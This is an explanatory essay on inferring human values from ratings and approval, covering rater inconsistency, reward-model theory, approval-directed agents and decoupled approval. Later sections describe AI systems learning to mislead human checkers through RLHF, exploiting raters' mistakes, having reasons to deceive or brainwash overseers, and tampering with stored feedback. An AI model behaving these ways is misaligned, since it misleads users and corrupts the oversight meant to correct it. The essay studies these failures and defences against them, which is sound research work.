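They propose four checks. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, or compare a rater's verdicts on different items that involve the same value. The score for repetition, for example, is the share of repeated items on which the rater gives the same verdict. When raters use a scale from 0 to 100, they count two ratings within 15 points of each other as the same verdict.

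None of these checks would detect a rater who consistently answers a different question from the one the developer intended. Two raters could follow Lambert's instructions and score perfectly even if one was thinking of her own needs and the other of the user's.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people talked to chatbots and scored the replies. They found 44 cases where a person's scores for the same reply from the same model differed by at least 15 points, and they sorted these cases by hand.

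| Type of rating | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The same polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political remark scored 63 and 85 |

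The greeting is a persuasive example, but the table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are, because it includes only ratings that had already changed. The classification also depends on the researchers' imagination, since they called a rating a non-attitude when they could not think of any preference that would explain it. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges fell into that category. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this pattern as support for their categories, but it follows almost automatically from how they sorted the cases.

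Some of the changes may also have a less dramatic explanation. People in PRISM began by scoring replies from several models side by side, so the same greeting might get 100 when it is the best of four and 10 when another model has written something warmer. If so, the rater has a preference among the replies, but it can't be inferred from one reply's score.

Estimates of how often raters are inconsistent vary widely. In the main analysis of PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs, or 19.9 per cent, had scores at least 15 points apart. In a check on about 44,000 pairs, the figure was 54.9 per cent. Even in the main analysis, only 65 of the 136 pairs contained the same reply word for word. In the other 71, the rater may have preferred one reply to the other.

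Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether wording affected the PluriHarms ratings, using three pairs of requests that they judged to be equivalent. Participants scored the two requests in a pair within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. In the most extreme case, a participant gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other request in the pair.

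That looks like a clear error, but some pairs are less clearly equivalent. In one pair, both versions ask how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one says the researcher won't exploit them. Elsewhere, Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to treat a stated wish to avoid harm as a reason for a lower score. A participant who did so here would have counted as inconsistent if the gap between their two scores was large enough.

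### Does filtering change one verdict in five?

The claim that removing inconsistent raters reverses 18.6 per cent of majority verdicts on harm comes from a simulation using the PluriHarms data. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random and called a request harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They compared the results of drawing from all raters, from the more consistent half, and from the less consistent half.

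Their appendix gives counts that are hard to reconcile with 18.6 per cent. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3 per cent), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7 per cent, so the published figure may combine them. If so, removing inconsistent raters changes the verdict on about one request in nine rather than one in five.

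The choice of requests also made reversals more likely than they would be in ordinary use. Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they chose 64 per cent of their requests from the three middle levels of an 11-level scale of harm. People are often almost evenly divided on such requests, so a small change in who votes can reverse the result. The participants also rated users' requests rather than an AI system's answers, so the reversal figure doesn't show how often a training comparison would be reversed.

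A more serious problem is how Ghafouri and colleagues decided who was inconsistent. They grouped the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance of an equal number of her scores chosen at random

A ratio well below 1 means that a rater's scores within a theme are more alike than her scores in general. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

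But requests on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose one rater gives 80 to every request involving children and 20 to every request about company executives. Her scores don't vary within a theme, so her ratio is 0 and she looks perfectly consistent. Another rater reads each request closely and, within both themes, gives 10 to the harmless ones and 90 to the dangerous ones. Her scores vary about as much within a theme as across the whole set, so her ratio is close to 1 and she looks as if she has no preferences. Removing the half who look inconsistent could remove some of the most careful raters.

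This might also explain why the more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. A rater who reacts to a request's theme will tend to condemn harmless requests about an alarming subject along with the dangerous ones, so her average would be higher even if the less consistent raters' values were just as firm. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the difference as a sign that unstable raters are more permissive.

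Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that inconsistent ratings may only show that raters weren't paying attention. They reply that raters who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that the inconsistency depends on the type of content. Another objection is that a statistical model could allow for each rater's unreliability. They answer that some ratings contain no information about values, and that calling these ratings noise hides the difference between a weak preference and none. This is right, but a model that learned to give such ratings little weight would do much of what they recommend. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting ratings in this way produces a better reward model.

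Ghafouri and colleagues' general point is that a developer who records only one verdict per item can't tell a firm preference from a guess. This does not depend on the 18.6 per cent figure. Repeating a small share of the items adds little work. They suggest 5 to 8 per cent, with at least 15 to 20 repeats for each rater.

### Language models in place of raters

Developers increasingly use language models to judge which of two answers is better, because this is faster and cheaper than asking people. In 2022, Anthropic described constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares answers according to written principles and its judgments help train another model. When the model judges whether an answer follows a principle, the method resembles giving human raters detailed guidelines.

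A model's verdict is harder to interpret when the question is which answer is more helpful. A human rater might be consulting her own wants or imagining the user's. A language model has learned from text that people wrote, and often from earlier human ratings, so the safest interpretation is that its verdict predicts what people would say. The quality of the evidence then depends on whose judgments the model predicts and how accurately.

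In the recent paper *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues tested how well AI safety models and several training methods predicted individual people's harm ratings. Adapting the predictions to each person improved them significantly, but considerable error remained. A developer who uses one unadapted model for everyone therefore loses some of the differences between people, even though the ratings were only weakly linked to measured values.

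Wu also ran the choice-blindness test on fifteen language models that acted as judges. The models almost always detected a swapped preference when their earlier reasoning was still in the text they were processing, but they missed more than half of the swaps when Wu removed that reasoning. Wu concludes that the models had detected swaps by shallow text matching, not by monitoring their own judgments.

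This failure is less surprising than the human one, since a model that no longer has its earlier reasoning may have no other record of why it chose an answer. But it affects how developers should test models that replace raters. If the earlier verdict is still in the model's context, the model can repeat it without comparing the answers again, and will seem more consistent than it is.

We learn less from retesting a model than from retesting a person, even when the retest is properly designed. A developer can usually set a model to give the same output for the same input. The model would then score a given reply to "Hello" identically every time and pass the test that some of the people in PRISM failed, whether or not the score reflected anything users cared about. A better test is to reword the request or reverse the order of the answers, which changes the input without changing the right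 verdict.

Replacing many raters with one model also means that their different errors no longer partly cancel out. If the model tends to favour longer answers, that bias will affect the whole set of comparisons. Using several models helps only if their errors differ. To sort the PluriHarms requests into themes, Ghafouri and colleagues used three models from different companies and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This precaution is sensible for a factual task that a person can check, but it is less reassuring for judgments of what users would want, because the models have learned from much of the same text and may agree on the same mistake.

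## What can a learner infer from approvals, and what must it assume?

A rater's verdict shows what she values only to someone who knows, or assumes, how she reached it. This also applies to a learner, a program that infers people's values from what they do or say. Its designers have to give it a rule for how probable each verdict would be under each set of values the rater might have. If the rule is wrong, the learner will draw false conclusions even from accurate data.

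### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a rule that covers many kinds of feedback. They start with a person whose wishes for a robot take the form of a reward function r, which gives a number to anything the robot might do. Whenever she gives feedback, she chooses from a set of options C, and each option c stands for some robot behaviour, ψ(c). The probability that she chooses c is

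P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably she chooses. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to pick the best option. With two options and β equal to 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about r.

The learner's main task is to decide what options the person was choosing between. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the learner infers that she would rather it stood still than did what it was about to do.

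Jeon and colleagues cite studies showing that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. Their model treats approval as a choice of what the robot did, and disapproval as a choice of what the person expected it to do. Suppose an answer is worth 5 to each of two raters, and β is 1. The first rater expected an answer worth 3 and approves with probability σ(5 − 3), or 0.88. The second expected one worth 7 and approves with probability 0.12. A learner that assumes both expected 5 would infer, after enough verdicts, that the answer is worth 7 to the first rater and 3 to the second.

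Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the learner may be wrong about which options a person had when nobody can observe those options. A diner who finishes a bland meal may have chosen it over going hungry, not over everything else on the menu. The formula also assumes that people make random mistakes, and make fewer of them when more is at stake. Errors of imagination don't follow this pattern. The students who underestimated their own stage fright mostly erred in the same direction, so a learner using this formula would treat their shared mistake as a shared preference. The formula also doesn't specify whether r represents the rater's own wishes or what she thinks the user wants.

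Even in simple comparisons, it is not obvious what people are trying to maximise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that people's preferences between short clips of behaviour depend more on regret than on total reward. Regret is the gap between what someone achieved and the best they could have achieved from where they started. Suppose one driver starts in heavy traffic and gets home in 50 minutes, the fastest time possible. Another starts on an empty road and takes 30 minutes when 20 were possible. A judge who goes by regret prefers the first drive. A learner that assumes she goes by total reward will infer that she likes long journeys. Adam Smith would have expected people to judge this way, since he thought they assess conduct against the situation that gave rise to it.

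The way people choose also changes while the learner is watching them. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods for inferring preferences from imperfect choices assumed that it stays fixed. Someone new to Korean food may order several dishes she turns out to dislike. A learner that treats her as an experienced diner will conclude that she likes them.

Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. This is a serious problem because feedback was meant to avoid badly written reward functions.

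### Approval that depends on a belief about someone else

The following example is an invented illustration, not a published result. It shows how far a learner can go wrong by leaving out one of the judge's beliefs. Because people project, the example assumes that a judge's imagined reaction lies somewhere between her own reaction and the one she attributes to the actor:

imagined reaction = w·v + (1 − w)·m

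Here v is the judge's own reaction, m is her belief about the actor's, and w is the weight of projection, from 0 to 1. She approves of any reaction within a distance t of the one she imagines.

Suppose a company passes over an employee for promotion. On a scale from 0 to 10, the judge's own anger in his position would be 2. She thinks he is the sort of man whose anger would be 8. If w is 0.5, she imagines an anger of 5, and if t is 2, she approves of any anger from 3 to 7.

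A learner that ignores m takes the middle of this range as her own reaction and infers that v is 5. It would describe a placid woman as fairly hot-tempered. It would also fail to predict that she would disapprove of the man if he reacted exactly as she would. That reaction, 2, is below the range, and she would think him strangely indifferent to his own career.

Telling the learner that m is 8 helps, but it still can't determine both w and v from the one equation it has, w·v + (1 − w)·8 = 5. The true values satisfy the equation, but so do w = 0.75 with v = 4, and w = 1 with v = 5.

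Now suppose the company also passes over a woman whom the judge thinks much calmer, with m = 4. The judge imagines an anger of 3 and approves of anything from 1 to 5. If the learner knows both beliefs, it can subtract one equation from the other:

(1 − w)·(8 − 4) = 5 − 3

This gives w = 0.5, and putting that back into either equation gives v = 2. The learner has recovered both how much she projects and how she would react herself.

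If the learner doesn't know her beliefs, it can recover neither w nor her own anger. If w is 0.5, her own anger could be 6, provided she thinks the two employees' anger would be 4 and 0. If w is 0.2, her own anger could be 9, provided she thinks theirs would be 4 and 1.5. A woman who would hardly mind and a woman who would be furious can therefore approve of the same reactions in other people. Her verdicts on more employees don't help, because each new employee adds one equation and one more unknown belief.

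The calculation also assumes that the judge projects equally onto everyone, although people seem to project less onto political opponents. Suppose the calmer employee is the judge's political opponent, and w is only 0.1 for that employee. The judge then imagines an anger of 3.8 instead of 3. A learner that assumes a single w would calculate that w is 0.7 and v is about 3.7, and it would have no sign of the error.

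The learner could ask the judge how angry she thinks each employee would be, which supplies the missing beliefs if she reports them accurately. Even then, v is only the reaction she relies on when she judges. If she has never lost a promotion and underestimates her own temper, the learner will have inferred her mistaken idea of how angry she would be.

### Any behaviour fits any values

The learner in the promotion example knew how the judge reached her verdicts and lacked only some of the numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer if it doesn't know how a person's values lead to her behaviour. They assumed the learner has complete data about her behaviour, so it already knows her policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation.

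The learner has to split this policy into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p. The planner turns her wants into actions, and it includes her biases, ignorance and weakness of will. A pair (p, R) fits if someone with that planner and those wants would do exactly what she does.

Any policy is consistent with every reward function, given a suitable planner. This is because one possible planner ignores the reward and produces that policy regardless. Huckleberry Finn's lie to the men hunting for runaway slaves is a practical example.

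| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on what he wants | Favours protecting Jim | Huck values Jim's freedom |
| Gives way to pity against his own wishes | Favours returning Jim to his owner | Huck values property and is weak |
| Does what Huck does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Huck values nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Huck does, 0 for anything else | Huck wants to do each thing he does |
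| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Huck does, 0 for anything else | Huck always does what he least wants |

Only the first two pairs are serious readings of the novel. The three absurd pairs predict his behaviour just as well, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe their general form.

When several explanations fit the data, we usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any pair that fits can be used to calculate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so their programs are close to the shortest possible. This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which any chosen pair has a very short program.

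A sensible pair probably needs a longer program. It has to describe people's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle questions people disagree about, such as what the rational choice would have been. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their case as a conjecture supported by argument.

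Their result about opposite values doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner p, they define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. If p and R together produce a person's behaviour, then −p and −R produce it too, because the two minus signs cancel. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program, so even if the sensible pair were the simplest, a pair with the opposite values would be almost as simple. For example, a rater who carefully picks helpful answers might want to help users and be good at it, or want to harm them and be reliably bad at it.

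This differs from the familiar ambiguities in learning a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the best known one, that Bradley–Terry comparisons identify only differences in reward. That ambiguity is harmless because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged, whereas reversing every score changes which answer a system should give. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes a useful approach to such problems by working out which reward functions would produce the same comparisons, then asking what a learner can still guarantee without knowing which of them is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner can guarantee very little. They cite a proof that, whatever an AI system does, it falls short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall under some reward function that the evidence allows.

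The reversal problem also appears in a recent method for learning from several experts of varying quality. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert k a trust weight α, so that the probability that she prefers i to j is

σ(α_k · (R_i − R_j))

An expert with a weight near zero answers nearly at random, and one with a negative weight tends to prefer the worse option. The paper proves that comparisons determine the rewards and the weights, apart from the rewards' zero point and a common rescaling of both. But only the products of weights and reward differences affect the predictions. Suppose three experts have weights of 2, 1 and −1. Changing these to −2, −1 and 1, and reversing the sign of every reward, leaves all the products the same. The learner can discover that one expert tends to disagree with the other two, but it has to assume which side is right.

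It is reasonable to assume that most experts have positive weights and that people usually pursue what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because a learner needs them to interpret behaviour but can't derive them from it. They compare this to Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People need such assumptions too. When they agree that a man who ate wasabi by mistake didn't want it, they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they make mistakes. Some of these may be moral, as Knobe and Roedder's two stories about George suggest.

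A learner that asks people what they value must still make assumptions about their answers. The policy already includes what a person would say in reply to every question, including whether she would call one of her own actions a mistake. Her replies are evidence of what she values only if the learner assumes she is usually sincere and knows her own mind. This assumption is good for most conversations, but the experiments on dancing and dialysis show that it sometimes fails even for people who are trying to be accurate.

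### Hidden context

A developer who makes the right assumptions about each rater can still make mistakes when combining the raters' verdicts. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a verdict but isn't an input to the reward model. A rater's income or the day of the week can be hidden context. So can her decision to judge an answer as herself or as the user, since the data doesn't record it.

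A reward model trained on such data must give each answer a single score, whatever the context was. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the usual Bradley–Terry method then ranks answers by their Borda count, a score that some voting systems use. It is the probability that raters prefer an answer to one drawn at random from the whole set, counting a comparison with itself as a half. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often.

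They give a small case with three options, in which the utilities show how much each option is worth to each group of raters.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Sixty per cent of raters prefer A to both B and C, and A is worth far more on average than B or C. Yet the reward model gives B the highest score, because B has the highest Borda count. B's count is the average of 0.4 (against A), 0.9 (against C) and 0.5 (against itself), which is 0.60. A's is the average of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, which is about 0.57.

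B overtakes A only because it beats C more often than A does. If the developer had never included C, A would have scored higher. A reward model's ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer included, even if no rater changes her mind.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives raters a reason to lie. In this case, the people who love A could claim to prefer C to B. B would then beat C only 30 per cent of the time, its Borda count would fall to 0.40, and A would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but customers whose feedback shapes a product they use every day might.

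No method that uses only comparisons, including Borda count, can always recover average utility, because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not how strongly. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone, and option B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. If B were instead worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the rest, its average would be −1. Raters would split evenly in both cases, so the learner would see the same data and couldn't tell whether B was better or worse than A on average.

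Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model still ranks answers by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer independently. Ordinary fluctuations in raters' attention may nearly meet this condition. Projection doesn't, because a rater's own tastes affect her verdicts on some answers much more than on others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that asks high-school students to rate a chatbot for advice on applying to college. Most of the students come from rich families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. To use invented figures, suppose reading about the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80 per cent of students and raises it by 20 units for the rest. Average utility rises by 3.2 units, but 80 per cent of the comparisons favour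 answers that leave the grant out.

The problem arose because these students accurately reported their own reactions. If the company had asked them to imagine being a student who couldn't afford college, many would probably have approved of an answer they had no use for themselves. Their approval would have been weaker evidence of what they wanted, but the chatbot would have given better advice. The company would still have to decide which students to have them imagine. Giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always right either. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous.

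Their own remedy was to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They did not tell the model which was which. In one version, the text of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when they trained the model on the helpfulness data alone, and 77 per cent when they trained it on the harmlessness data alone. The figure fell to 53 per cent when they combined the two, which correctly indicated that something outside the text was affecting the verdicts.

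They also tried prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. When they used another version of their method and scored each answer by the low end of its range, this fell to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. A wide range of scores can be a sign that raters are judging by different standards, but it doesn't show what those standards are.

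*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a further limit on reward models that give each answer an average score and a spread. If every average and every spread were ten times larger, the model would predict the same comparisons, so comparisons can't determine either. The 53 per cent figure is a ratio, so it doesn't change when both are multiplied by ten.

The paper solves this by adding two anchors, fixed levels that an answer may or may not reach. For example, suppose 84 per cent of raters score an answer above 4, and 50 per cent score it above 6. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average must be 6 and the standard deviation must be 2, because 84 per cent of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below its average. Approval of a single answer could serve as such an anchor and provide information that comparisons leave out.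 But the calculation works only if each level means the same thing to every rater. If Jeon and colleagues are right that people approve relative to what they expected, "good enough" is a different level for each rater.

### Imagined situations as data

A learner might make more progress by examining how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a hand that only one unlikely combination could beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. Her call is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

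If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but would still have to assume that the parts of the program do what their names suggest. Observers could also learn what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand, but they would need the usual assumptions about people to interpret her play.

Armstrong later developed the idea that preferences exist inside people's mental models. A partial preference is a judgment that one imagined situation is better than another, made within the person's current model of the world. For example, someone might imagine a friend believing a lie about two other friends, and judge this worse than the same situation without the lie. Counting such judgments as the person's preferences is a normative assumption. This assumption avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result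 because it relies on what happens in the person's mind as well as on what the person does.

People make very few of these judgments at any moment. A woman who is explaining something isn't thinking about her taste in music, though she could tell you about it at once. *One-step hypothetical preferences* suggests counting the judgments she would make if something, such as an email or a friend's question, briefly brought a situation to mind. She would only have to picture the situation and react to it, without answering. Nobody could test her on every possible prompt, so an AI system would have to estimate most of her reactions.

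Armstrong wants to learn a person's values without changing them, so he uses only short prompts and counts each reaction as if its prompt were the first in a period of perhaps a week. Treating each prompt as the first also reduces the problem that the order of someone's reading can determine the values she ends up with. Some of the questions would still be new to her, such as whether a surviving tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong describes her reaction as a first small step towards what she would think on reflection. Yudkowsky's proposal instead uses what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

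On this approach, the grave judge's imagined laughter is direct evidence of a preference, even though she is not amused. But it shows what she prefers as she pictures the situation, and people often picture situations badly. If a student feels only slightly reluctant when she imagines dancing in front of a class, Armstrong's method would record that as one of her partial preferences. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh it against the preference she would have while actually dancing.

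Armstrong expects people's reactions to depend on how and when they are asked a question, and to contradict each other more on unfamiliar questions than on ordinary ones. He thinks the patterns in these contradictions will themselves be informative. A commenter on the proposal gave the example of someone who prefers an apple to an orange today and the orange tomorrow, which the formal version of the theory doesn't allow. Armstrong replied that these preferences are conditional, and may depend, for example, on what the person ate the day before. This removes the contradiction, but the commenter answered that such conditions are easy to overlook. A learner that missed this one would record the preference for apples without recording that it ends once the person has eaten one.

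Someone else asked whether the questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them. A person might answer a question about Neanderthals at random, then defend her answer to stay consistent. Armstrong replied that the later defence doesn't matter, because nobody would really put all these questions to her. He accepted that some reactions would have been different in other circumstances, but his reply doesn't address the initial random choice. Her reaction would be what Ghafouri and colleagues call a constructed preference or, if she had no view at all, a non-attitude. Estimating it without asking her doesn't make it more informative.

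*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* criticises his larger plan to combine each person's partial preferences into a single utility function. In the plan, people's preferences about their preferences help determine how the others are combined. The critic, who is sympathetic to the project, thinks it has too many parts designed by hand. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing such parts, then got better results from large models that learned their own. The critic also suspects that most of the problem is finding out which mental model a judgment is based on. "I'd rather have the apple" is easy to record, but the learner also has to know what the speaker thinks an apple is and why she wants one.

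The critic also worries that people give bad advice about how to combine their own preferences. Someone might sincerely say that she wants her values to be as simple as possible, without realising that a machine could do this by discarding most of what she cares about. She is endorsing an abstract idea that she has never seen put into practice. Lewis would have discounted her endorsement too, because she hasn't fully imagined what she says she wants.

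A commenter thought the critic was overcomplicating the problem. The commenter suggested that a learner could find every reasonable way to extend a person's known preferences to new cases, construct examples where those extensions conflict, and ask her about them. This is a sensible way to choose questions, and it would help wherever she has a settled view. The critic replied that people can't always say reliably what they value, particularly about situations far from their own experience.

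The critic's example is a person who says she wants to stay healthy. She may care about health in general, or about keeping the body she has. Every choice she has made so far fits both descriptions, because with present medicine they lead to the same result. They would lead to different results if a doctor offered to replace her organs with machines that worked better. The commenter's learner would ask her about this, but she might never have thought about it.

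## What happens when a system is trained to win approval?

A learner that only observes people's verdicts may misread them, but it doesn't influence them. Developers usually also use the verdicts to train the system that writes the next answers. Those answers affect what a rater pictures when she judges, and training makes the system more likely to give answers that win her approval, including those that win it because of her mistakes.

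Suppose raters judge answers to tax questions. In this invented example, they approve of 80 per cent of correct answers, 20 per cent of plainly wrong ones, and 95 per cent of answers that are wrong but convincing. At first, half the system's answers are correct and 2.5 per cent are wrong but convincing. Each round of training makes a kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often raters approve of it. The last column compares how often raters approve of correct and wrong answers.

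| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers that raters approve | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 52% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 91% | 80% | 0.96 |
| 20 | 39% | 89% | 0.84 |

The raters' standards stay the same throughout. Training first removes the plainly wrong answers, so the system improves. But after three rounds, most of the remaining mistakes are convincing, and approval no longer helps distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Further training makes convincing mistakes more common than correct answers, while the approval rate keeps rising.

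Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a similar turning point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller models to imitate it, and then optimised answers to score well with the smaller models. The smaller models scored the answers higher and higher, but the large model's scores rose and then fell.

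A system can win approval by changing what the rater imagines. Suppose a user asks what to eat before dawn so that he can fast until sunset. A rater who has never fasted can't easily tell whether the suggested meal will last him that long. If the answer describes him as comfortable all afternoon, she will probably picture him that way and approve, though she might change her mind if she tried the plan for a day. Training on her approval rewards the system for that description whether or not the meal is filling.

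Experiments provide evidence that ordinary training can have this effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked people to check a model's answers within a few minutes. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing them that it was right but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 per cent for questions about a long text and by 18 per cent for programming.

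### Choosing actions by predicted approval

*Approval directed agents* (2014), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, was an early proposal to make AI systems safer by having them rely on human approval. It describes an agent, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no goal of its own, such as making money for Hugh, to pursue by whatever means work.

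Hugh does not have to rate every action, because Arthur only predicts how Hugh would rate it. Arthur can predict the rating Hugh would give if he had several hours to decide, with assistants and powerful computers. Even so, Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so in chess he would play moves that Hugh thinks are good instead of the best moves. Christiano hoped to raise this limit gradually by having Arthur help Hugh become a better overseer.

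Christiano argued that mistakes in such a design would do less damage than mistakes in a goal. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would behave carelessly too, but wouldn't try to hide the problem. A system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error, since people might otherwise correct it. *Act based agents*, a related essay, argues that even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they wouldn't approve of being killed.

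Ratings must also reflect how bad an outcome would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99 per cent likely to be the best action. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for an unnecessary detour, crossing has an expected rating of only 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

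Arthur relies on a hypothetical reaction, as Lewis's definition of value does, so the same question arises of how far to idealise it. Christiano worried that someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, so he preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. A comment on later work of this kind, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, describes the target as what someone would want to happen soon if she had a long time to think about it. In chess, the agent would look for the next move she would choose after a long analysis, without adopting her goal of winning the game.

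An agent that tries to cause high ratings has a reason to deceive or brainwash the person who gives them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains how an approval-directed agent could avoid this in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), following an earlier discussion by Abram Demski. The agent submits each plan to the person's present judgment. The person would reject a plan to brainwash them, even though they would approve of it after being brainwashed.

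This removes Arthur's reason to change Hugh's judgment later, but Arthur can still exploit mistakes Hugh already makes. If Hugh would approve of a convincing but wrong tax answer, even after thinking about it, Arthur will give that answer. Christiano acknowledged that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find actions Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. He suggested making the agent's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that it would never search for such actions. He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build a capable agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

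Byrnes adds two practical problems. A capable agent would consider far too many plans for a person to judge, so it would need a learned model of her judgment, and that model might be wrong. And if the agent were inventing a new technology, she wouldn't understand its plans well enough to judge them, so even an accurate model of her judgment would be inadequate.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

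A system might also change the record of a person's approval without changing her mind, for example by altering the file that stores her ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) develops Christiano's idea into a training method that removes one incentive to do this.

In ordinary training, an agent takes an action and receives feedback on it. If the action also inflates the feedback, the agent learns to repeat the action. Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button that adds 10 to whatever score it receives. Pressing the button deserves 0, but the agent receives 10, so it learns to press.

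With decoupled approval, the agent samples two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one, and asks for feedback on the other. In this example, working deserves a score of 1 and pressing the button deserves 0, but pressing it adds 10 to whatever score is given. If the policy is equally likely to choose either action, the agent will have pressed the button half the times it asks about working. Working therefore scores (1 + 11)/2, or 6, on average, and pressing scores (0 + 10)/2, or 5. The button raises both averages by 5, so working still leads by 1, as it would if the button had no effect on scores.

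The same reasoning works for any policy. Let s be the situation, a the action taken, k the action that the agent asks about, and c the amount that a adds to the score. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

(approval of k + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)

where π(k | s) is the probability that the policy chooses k, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ to make k more likely. Because the agent samples a and k independently, c does not depend on k. The average of ∇ log π(k | s) over the policy's own choices is always zero, so the part of the update that comes from c averages to zero. Only the person's real approval affects the average direction of training.

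The method also trains the agent myopically, meaning it learns to choose the action with the highest immediate approval and ignore later approval. The person is supposed to consider long-term consequences when she judges, so the agent doesn't have to plan for them.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated room where an agent collected apples. The simulation stored feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the agent's actions changed the recorded feedback by more than a fixed amount.

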